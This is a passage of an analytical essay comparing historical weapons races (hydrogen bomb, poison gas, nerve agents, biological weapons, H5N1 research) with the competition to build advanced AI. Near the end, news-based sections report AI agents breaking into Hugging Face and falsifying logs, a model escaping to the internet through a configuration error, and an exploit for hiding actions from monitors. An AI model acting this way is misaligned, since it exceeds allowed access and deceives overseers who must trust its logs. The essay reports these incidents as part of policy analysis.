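Records in Moscow could settle some of this. Minutes and draft orders from the months before 31 January 1950 would show whether Soviet leaders had already approved a full programme. If they had, Truman's announcement can't have caused it. If later drafts give his announcement as the reason, the case that rivalry drove the programme becomes stronger. Soviet laboratory reports from 1952 to 1955 would show whether scientists learned anything useful from the fallout, which would help test York's guess that the Soviets would otherwise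 have needed until 1957 or 1958. Those who argue that the bomb was a choice would gain most from papers showing that Stalin, or his successors after 1953, had considered limiting tests. Truman never offered Stalin such a limit, so without those papers historians can only guess how he would have responded.

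## Do chemical and biological weapons show the same pattern?

Governments did try to ban chemical and biological weapons. In 1899 several of them promised not to fire shells filled with poison gas, but Germany was using gas by 1915. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty outlawing biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed. These cases therefore come closer than the nuclear ones to testing whether weapons arrive despite efforts to prevent them. Neither kind of weapon needs fissile material, so many more countries could have made them.

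### Gas in the First World War

At The Hague in 1899, Germany, France, Russia and other countries declared that they would not use shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Britain joined them in 1907, but the United States refused. So before any army had gas that was effective in battle, governments had recognised the danger, and most of the future combatants in the First World War had promised not to use the weapon.

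On 22 April 1915 the German army released gas near Ypres in Belgium. Germany could claim to have kept to the wording of the declaration because it had not used shells. Britain replied with gas at Loos that September, and the other main armies soon followed. Their decisions were hardly independent, since after Ypres they all knew that gas worked and that an enemy had it. The Soviet Union was in much the same position after Hiroshima.

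Gas is the closest example so far of a weapon that arrived despite attempts to prevent it, though those attempts were weak. The 1899 Hague declaration restricted only the use of gas shells, so a government could research and stockpile gas without breaking it. The declaration provided for no inspections, and it ceased to apply if a country that had not signed it joined the war.

### The nerve agents that only Germany had

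In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for insecticides. Germany kept the discovery secret and made tabun in large quantities. According to HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, the Allies knew nothing about it until the Red Army overran the factory in Poland in 1945. British and American intelligence had missed several clues, largely because they assumed their own countries were ahead in the field.

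As far as anyone knows, nobody repeated this discovery for eight years. If inventions arrive on schedule, somebody else should have had roughly a 37% chance of making it each year, and the chance of so long a gap would have been only 2.5%. With a 10% chance each year, it would have been 43%. The gap is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that inventions arrive on schedule, but it easily fits the claim that they arrive eventually.

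This is only one case, and people remember it because it is surprising. Because the factory was captured, we also can't tell how much longer the Allies would have taken to find tabun themselves. Even so, nerve agents fit Clancy's distinction well. Physicists everywhere saw the importance of fission as soon as they read about it, whereas few chemists outside Germany had a reason to look for tabun.

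Germany never used its nerve agents in battle. The best-known explanation comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, who described a meeting with Hitler in May 1943, after the defeat at Stalingrad. Hitler believed that only Germany had the nerve agent tabun, and he wanted to know whether to use gas against the advancing Allies. Otto Ambros, I.G. Farben's chief chemist, replied that he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad". He said it had appeared in print as early as 1902 and that nerve agents were in published patents. Hitler left abruptly, and nothing more came of the idea.

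Ambros was wrong. Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. The patent was secret, and Dinan thinks that Ambros, who sat on the company's board, must have known this and lied to prevent the use of gas. But Ambros may have sincerely assumed that foreign chemists had found whatever German chemists had found. If so, he reached a false conclusion by the same reasoning as people who expect every important discovery to have several discoverers.

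Hitler had other reasons to hold back. Ambros had already warned him that the Allies could make far more mustard gas than Germany, so they could have retaliated even without nerve agents. *The Nazis developed sarin gas but Hitler was afraid to use it* reports that in February 1943 Churchill told his military chiefs that if Germany used gas on the Russians, Britain would respond by "drenching the German cities with gas on the largest possible scale". Sarah Pruitt, writing for the History channel's website, adds that gas would have contaminated ground that German troops then had to cross. She finds little solid evidence for the popular idea that Hitler's experience of the First World War put him off. Early in the war, Germany was winning without gas, lacked raw materials and did not yet have many of its newest agents in usable form.

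*The Military Conflict*, from the University of Texas at Austin, calls historians' answers to the question speculative, which seems fair. Germany's mistaken belief that its enemies also had tabun was probably one reason among several. If it did matter, it made Germany more cautious, whereas the supposed missile gap led the Americans to build more weapons. Germany had already built its weapon and was deciding whether to use it, and at that stage, believing that the enemy has the same weapon is a reason for caution.

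### Four biological weapons programmes

Biological weapons use living organisms or their toxins to cause disease. Several countries worked on them long before modern genetics.

| Programme | Began | Connection with other programmes | Ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | 1928 | Later drew on declassified American documents | Unclear |
| Japan | Early 1930s | Passed results to the United States after the war | 1945 |
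| Britain | 1940 | Worked closely with the United States and Canada | Before 1969 |
| United States | Early 1940s | British wartime work, then Japanese results | 1969 |

The Soviet and Japanese programmes seem to have been the most independent. Japan experimented on prisoners and used its weapons against China. After the war the United States protected the Japanese scientists from prosecution in return for their findings, so the American programme drew on one that had begun separately. In the Soviet Union, Lavrenti Beria took over the biological programme in 1939, several years before he ran the atomic one.

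Britain and the United States shared a single biological weapons effort during the war. Britain had started partly because it feared German biological weapons, although Germany had almost no offensive programme. The fear of a German atomic bomb was a similar mistake. Counting Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan as four separate inventors would therefore exaggerate how inevitable biological weapons were, though the Soviet and Japanese programmes are decent evidence that more than one country would have tried to develop them.

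### The American renunciation and the Soviet expansion

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, calls the decision highly unusual and unexpected. The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses. Nixon's stated reasons included the danger that the effects of such weapons could be impossible to control. But he also had thousands of nuclear warheads, which could more reliably do whatever he might have wanted biological weapons to do.

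Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. They dropped Britain's proposed ban on research. Accounts differ on whether the British draft had provided for on-site inspection, but the final treaty did not. Governments began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

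At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the number of people involved at 65,000. The expanded programme relied on new biotechnology, including recombinant DNA (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Western biologists had a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but it had no effect on Soviet military scientists working in secret.

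Soviet leaders seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too, and the American government had encouraged this belief. From the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign that falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent told the Soviets that the work was continuing. The historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*) and think it may have strengthened a suspicion the Soviets already had. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they argue that, at a minimum, Soviet officials appear to have increased production of one weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

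*Are you really in a race?* treats this as a "bioweapons gap", another mistaken race. It adds that the Soviets thought the Americans were ahead in genetics, so they may have feared falling behind as well as being cheated. Soviet leaders intensified the work again in January 1973, at about the time the false reports reached them, which suggests the reports may have influenced them. However, they had approved the main expansion more than a year earlier.

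The mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. After a decade of research, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against. CISSM attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, military officers and arms industry officials, who presumably had careers and budgets to protect. Soviet documents in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show leaders debating how to cover up the programme in the last years of the Cold War, while the United States and Britain were protesting about it. Nobody outside Russia knows for certain when the programme ended or whether all of it has.

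Supporters of the inevitability thesis can fairly point out that the convention failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme. But this is weak evidence that weapons arrive despite efforts to prevent them, because the Soviet Union was only pretending to try to stop these weapons. It shows more clearly how a ban can fail when nobody can check compliance. Other countries could have detected a test that broke Bundy's proposed ban, but a secret biological laboratory gives off no signal that they could detect in the same way, and American intelligence about the Soviet programme was poor throughout the 1970s.

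### Two laboratories and one bird flu virus

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. They wanted to know whether the natural virus might start a human pandemic. Critics feared that the altered viruses could escape, or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

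This looks like a case of multiple discovery because the teams were separate, but they belonged to the same small field and were pursuing the same question. Both also depended on money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports, so one agency could have turned down both projects. That makes the two results weaker evidence of what would have happened under a ban than two results with unconnected funders would be.

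In December 2011 an American advisory board urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key parts out of the two papers. It reversed its advice in March 2012. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper, but 6 of the 18 members still opposed publishing certain details of Fouchier's. The journals published both papers in full that May and June.

The researchers meanwhile agreed in January 2012 to a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. Fouchier told WFDD (2012), an American radio station, that he had agreed only reluctantly, because he considered the research urgent. In January 2013, 40 scientists declared that the pause had served its purpose. Arms Control Law's *Lifting the Moratorium on “Gain-of-Function” Scientific Research on Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2013) points out that they did so before the American government had finished its new rules for the work.

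In *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium* (2013), the heads of NIH and its infectious disease institute called the year's discussions highly productive. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, called restarting the research "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. In an editorial, *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent assessment, though it thought the pause had led to closer scrutiny of the research.

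Funding seems to have restrained the two teams more than the voluntary agreement did. When the pause ended, Fouchier planned to resume his non-NIH-funded work within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules. Both teams had their main results before the pause began, so it delayed only later experiments.

In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for "gain-of-function research" on influenza and two other kinds of virus. Officials use this term for experiments that, among other things, make a virus or other agent more harmful or more contagious. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions. New guidance in January 2017 replaced the general pause with case-by-case review, and funding resumed at the end of that year. The government issued another policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump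 ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, but in January 2026 people still disagreed about the terms and definitions, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress.

The detailed policy came out in July 2026. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and prohibits federal funding for research it classes as dangerous, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Borderline projects can still receive money if an independent board finds that they fall outside the prohibited class. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, reads the policy as ruling out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and the creation of mirror-image bacteria.

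CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy should take effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objects that it will make the country worse at dealing with outbreaks. The policy does not yet prohibit privately funded research, and it can't bind other governments. In the fifteen years since the two experiments, American officials have gone from funding this kind of work to refusing to fund it, and changed their minds several times in between.

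### What a general rule would have to explain

| Case | Parallel? | Independent? | Danger recognised? | Built? | Later given up? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in the First World War | Yes | Little, after Ypres | Yes, by 1899 | Yes | Mostly |
| Nerve agents | Not before 1945 | No second discovery known | After the discovery | Yes | Mostly |
| Biological weapons before 1969 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | By Britain and the United States; Japan was defeated |
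| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | No active American programme | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| H5N1 studies | Yes | Partly; same main funder | Yes, though disputed | Yes | Paused; American funding due to end |

Every entry in the "Built?" column is "yes", but a list of well-known weapons can be expected to have that selection bias. The other columns vary too much to support a rule that several parties make dangerous inventions at about the same time. The nerve agents directly contradict that rule, and in most of the other cases the parties were learning from one another or shared a source of funding.

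Rivalry doesn't explain everything either. The United States gave up biological weapons while its main rival, the Soviet Union, still had them, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after the Americans had stopped. Defenders of the conditional position can reply that nuclear weapons left the United States with nothing decisive to gain from biological ones, but the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, and it made the opposite decision within about two years. Unless Soviet leaders expected biological weapons to give them something that nuclear weapons couldn't, the difference must have come from mistaken beliefs or from who had influence in each government. This gives some support to people who emphasise choice.

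Nerve agents are hard to reconcile with the view that dangerous inventions result from deliberate choices. I.G. Farben discovered tabun without looking for a new kind of weapon. The German government could have declined to manufacture it, but it could hardly have prevented a discovery that nobody expected.

The failed bans of 1899 and 1972 had no inspectors, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Still, investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Inspection may be the reason this treaty has done better than the earlier ones. But governments agreed to it after the Cold War, when the countries with the largest stockpiles also had nuclear weapons and little use for gas, so they might have given up their chemical weapons without the treaty.

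## Who is racing in AI, and what would winning bring?

Governments ordered the atomic and hydrogen bombs, paid for them and kept control of them. Advanced AI is being built by companies, mostly with money from investors and customers, and anyone with a phone can use some version of it. These companies are clearly competing with one another and with companies in China, but people who study China disagree about whether its government is trying to beat the United States to anything like a bomb. Anyone who argues from the bomb to AI should say whether they mean the race between companies or one between governments.

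### Companies, customers and no war

Leaps in AI have come partly from companies trying to outdo one another, as Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. When they wrote in September, Anthropic was preparing a stock listing that could break records, while OpenAI had put off its own for the year. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest listing in history.

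In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield worried that fear of a Chinese project would lead the United States to rush to build general AI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. He estimated that this would cost about $84 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Anthropic has now raised nearly that much from investors in one stock listing.

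| | Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builders | One Allied project | American and Soviet state laboratories | Several American and Chinese companies |
| Who pays | Governments | Governments | Mainly investors and customers |
| At war with the main rival? | Yes | No | No |
| The main rival's effort | Small, and not aimed at a wartime bomb | Serious | Serious among companies; the state's aims are in dispute |
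| Sales along the way | None | None | Constant |
| What insiders feared | Hitler getting it first | A Soviet monopoly, or slaughter on a new scale | A rival's lead, misuse, and losing control of it |

Restraint is easier when rivals are not at war. Roosevelt couldn't ask Hitler whether Germany was building a bomb, but Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Waiting a few months also doesn't risk defeat in a war already under way.

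AI companies have customers, which makes restraint harder. Germany saved money and workers by not attempting a bomb, but an AI company that stops improving its models loses sales, so it would have a reason to continue even if it stopped worrying about China.

### Calls for another Manhattan Project

American officials have compared quite different AI plans to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on it to reach general AI before a rival did. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. That Energy Department programme aims to speed up scientific research with AI rather than to beat a rival.

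Companies have made the comparison too. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for general AI) and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats the story from the New Yorker, along with many later examples. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulation could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing said it would let China take the lead. When OpenAI commented on the Trump administration's AI plans, it mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules on training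 data.

Transformer has its own position in this argument, since its main funder also pays for work on catastrophic risks and the article draws on a paper that its author wrote with other critics of the race story. Still, the examples show that many people who warned about China stood to gain from the warning. The US Air Force also stood to gain when it warned of a missile gap, and it was wrong. But scientists and officials who wanted the hydrogen bomb for their own reasons were right that the Soviet Union could build one. So a speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim about a rival, but we can't tell from them whether the claim is true.

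### What China is trying to do

China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's later plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of the national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does cautiously promise that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

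Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the Communist Party sees AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years or so. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further and calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks the idea is dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

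Official plans are weaker evidence than they look, because a government running a secret crash programme would leave it out of its published strategy, as Roosevelt's government did. Computing power is better evidence, since training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at general AI on the Silicon Valley model would require. Similar evidence from wartime German physics papers reassured Peierls.

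The plans also describe only the state's aims, but in the United States companies are pursuing general AI. The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. These companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to general AI, and think it will need a body that can interact with the physical world.

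But some of this difference may come more from shortages than from aims. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the reason, they might bet more on scale once they have more chips and capital.

People inside Chinese companies feel they are in a race. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that if he slacked off, other companies would still develop their models and end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded, as translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu speaks only for himself, but his reasoning is similar to that of American developers who fear a Chinese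 lead.

China is therefore a real competitor, unlike Germany in 1942, but the evidence that its government is sprinting to build general AI is thin. Belfield's warning applies to people who assume that China must be sprinting because it is a real competitor.

### What counts as winning

Under President Biden, many American policymakers came to believe that general AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that it is close. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. A country that lost a race of that kind would sell less, but nobody could dictate terms to it.

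The two definitions lead to different results in the earlier example of two states and one weapon. If the prize is lasting dominance, each state does better by building, no matter what the other does. But the advantage from building alone may be small enough for trust to matter if the prize is market share. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance.

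History partly supports that view. For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it couldn't make Stalin accept international control or stop him from building his own. Someone who expects lasting dominance can reply that AI, unlike atomic bombs, may soon do much of the work of improving itself, so a small lead could grow, though nobody knows how quickly.

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines because there was so much to gain. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace his argument through later predictions, and point out that the belief in such gains itself creates pressure to get there first.

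How large a lead the United States needs is just as unclear. Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over autocracies, chiefly China, Chinese projects will overtake them. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that US policies seem to be based on the idea that a larger lead is always better. She thinks the fear of being overtaken is more psychological than factual. If she is right, the United States could widen its lead for years without feeling safe enough to slow down.

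Amodei's condition also assumes that China would keep up its pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and read what American researchers publish. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, so the gap might not change much. Limits on the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

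These are one analyst's estimates, and Chinese companies might find other ways to improve. But a country that relies on the leader's work can look like an independent rival until the leader slows down. The Soviet Union also depended on American work for its first atomic bomb, and nobody in Washington knew how much.

### A race to bring in the Trojan horse

An atomic bomb threatened the country it was aimed at, but an AI system that its makers cannot control would threaten them too. The earlier cases had only faint versions of this danger. Heisenberg, for example, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and Nixon worried that nobody could contain a biological weapon.

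Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who blogs as worldspiritsockpuppet, compares AI developers to rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates. Each city wants to get its horse inside before its enemies bring in theirs, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. In her analogy, seeing a rival pull in a horse isn't a good enough reason for a city to want the biggest one in its own square.

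She distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions might play furiously at a tournament where all the prizes were for checkers, but they would be making a mistake. In the same way, many people can race to build AI even if going fast isn't in their own interest. The difference matters because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and not trying to reach an agreement with rivals, who they assume would lose too much by stopping.

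The two-state example can show when Grace is right. In its first version, a state got 4 for building alone, 3 if both held back, 2 if both built and 0 if only the other built. The new version adds a chance q that each system built escapes control, independently of the other. If either escapes, both states get −10 instead of the payoffs above. The numbers are illustrative.

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too. By building, A expects

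4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q,

which is more than 3 only if q is below 1/14, or about 7%.

If B builds, A faces B's risk even when it holds back, and expects −10q. If A builds as well, both systems have to stay under control for it to get its 2, so it expects

2(1 − q)² − 10[1 − (1 − q)²] = 12(1 − q)² − 10.

That is better than −10q only if q is below 1/6, or about 17%.

| q | If B holds back: A holds back / builds | If B builds: A holds back / builds | A's best choice |
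| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3 / 4 | 0 / 2 | Build |
| 5% | 3 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 0.83 | Build |
| 10% | 3 / 2.6 | −1 / −0.28 | Do what B does |
| 20% | 3 / 1.2 | −2 / −2.32 | Hold back |

Below about 7%, the states are in a race in Grace's strict sense. Each builds regardless of what the other does, even though at 5% each would get 3 if both held back and can expect only 0.83 if both build. Above about 17%, a state does better by holding back even if its rival builds, so a state that builds is making a mistake by its own standards.

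Between those values, A's best choice is to do what B does, so trust matters again. At 10%, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 64% likely to do the same. At 15%, that threshold falls to about 13%. Holding back therefore takes less trust when the technology is more dangerous, provided that both sides recognise the danger.

The two states may disagree about the risk, q. Suppose A thinks q is 5% and B thinks it is 10%. A's estimate is low enough that it will build whatever B does. B knows this and so builds too, although it expects to end up worse off than if neither had the technology. In this example, a builder's best choice depends only on the risk from its own system, however dangerous it thinks its rival's is. A developer that believes its own safeguards are unusually good will therefore go ahead even while warning everybody about the danger of AI.

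The 17% threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that the two systems fail independently. If they were so alike that either both escaped control or neither did, a second one would add no danger, so A would always do better to build once B had, and there would be no threshold. Companies use similar methods and copy one another, so their systems' failures are probably partly linked.

Nobody has measured q, and the people building AI disagree about it. Elon Musk, whose company builds AI, put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 20%, according to the Irish news site The Journal. If that were the total risk from two independent builders, q would be about 10.6% for each, which is in the range where a builder's best choice is to copy its rival. With more builders, q would be lower. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good".

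Amodei (2026) objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on how carefully people build it and how governments supervise them. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that only this view could justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to set a good example, and finds the company's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei is surely right that care affects q. But if care takes time, racing raises q, and a state that thinks q is safely below 7% could push it above that by hurrying.

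### What the builders did in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, said there was a real risk of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. By contrast, Szilard petitioned in 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready, and asked only for limits on its use.

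The first pause followed an accident. During a safety exercise that month, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that its next model might be able to carry out exceptionally dangerous cyberattacks.

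In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training again and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown ways out, which OpenAI says it closed. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The evaluators had not checked OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

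These incidents show that developers sometimes lose control of their current systems, and that at least one developer will pause briefly when it happens. We can't use them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their response fits the middle range of the example, where each will hold back if the others do, but companies would also respond this way if they wanted credit for caution and didn't expect anyone to hold them to it.

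On 30 November they went further. Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments and audits, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved system if it was far beyond their understanding. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports these proposals and Sacks's objection that Amodei's rules would suit large companies, which can afford them, and hurt small ones. That is a fair worry about Anthropic's motives, though Transformer describes Sacks himself as an investor in several large technology companies.

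Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved dozens of engineers to work on safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller research projects were continuing. If ChinaTalk's estimate of the American lead is right, six weeks would use up less than a quarter of it even if Chinese companies didn't slow down. So the delay is evidence that a company can manage a short pause, but we can infer little from it about whether a company would accept one long enough to lose its lead.

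Alexandr Wang's change of emphasis is more striking. In January 2025, as head of the AI company Scale, he ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and urged researchers to leave their default path.

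Trump has refused to impose any limits on AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he also said that "we have to be careful". In January 1950 Truman likewise overruled the scientists who had advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, but the people asking Trump for limits in 2026 also own and run the companies that they want him to limit.

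He has been more willing to talk to China. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese version called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

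In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Bessent said that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and three days before the meeting his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

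This is still more than Truman tried in 1950, when he never asked Stalin about limiting hydrogen bombs. But neither the incident channel nor the military agreement restricts how powerful an AI system either country may build. U.S. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In early December there was no new American law, and the companies were still deciding for themselves how long to wait.

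## Can AI be held back by materials, secrecy or inspection?

A government that wanted AI companies to wait longer than they chose to would need a way to make them. Governments that feared the spread of nuclear weapons tried to prevent it by controlling the material, keeping the knowledge secret and sending inspectors. The expense of a bomb also deterred many countries.

### Chips and fissile material

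Fissile material has few other uses, and making it requires large, special plants. Carl Robichaud recounts in Asterisk that in 1974 the exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of equipment that they would sell only to buyers who accepted international safeguards.

Controlling uranium ore worked much less well. Ord thinks the United States and Britain could not have kept their wartime hold on the supply for long, because low-grade ore is abundant. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that General Groves believed the Soviet Union would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use its poorer ore quickly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

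Computing power is probably the closest thing AI has to fissile material, as Robichaud suggests. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium more than ore, since they are made from common materials by a process that very few firms have mastered. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those. A few governments could together cut off the supply of new chips more completely than Groves ever cut off uranium.

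Chips are harder to control once they leave the factory. Companies buy them by the million for ordinary business, and the same chip can be used to train a frontier model or run a bank's customer service chatbot. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the three months to late July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). A government that guarded chips as closely as plutonium would shut down a large part of the computer industry. Zaidi and Dafoe make the same comparison, noting that controls on the nuclear supply chain seem to disrupt industry relatively little.

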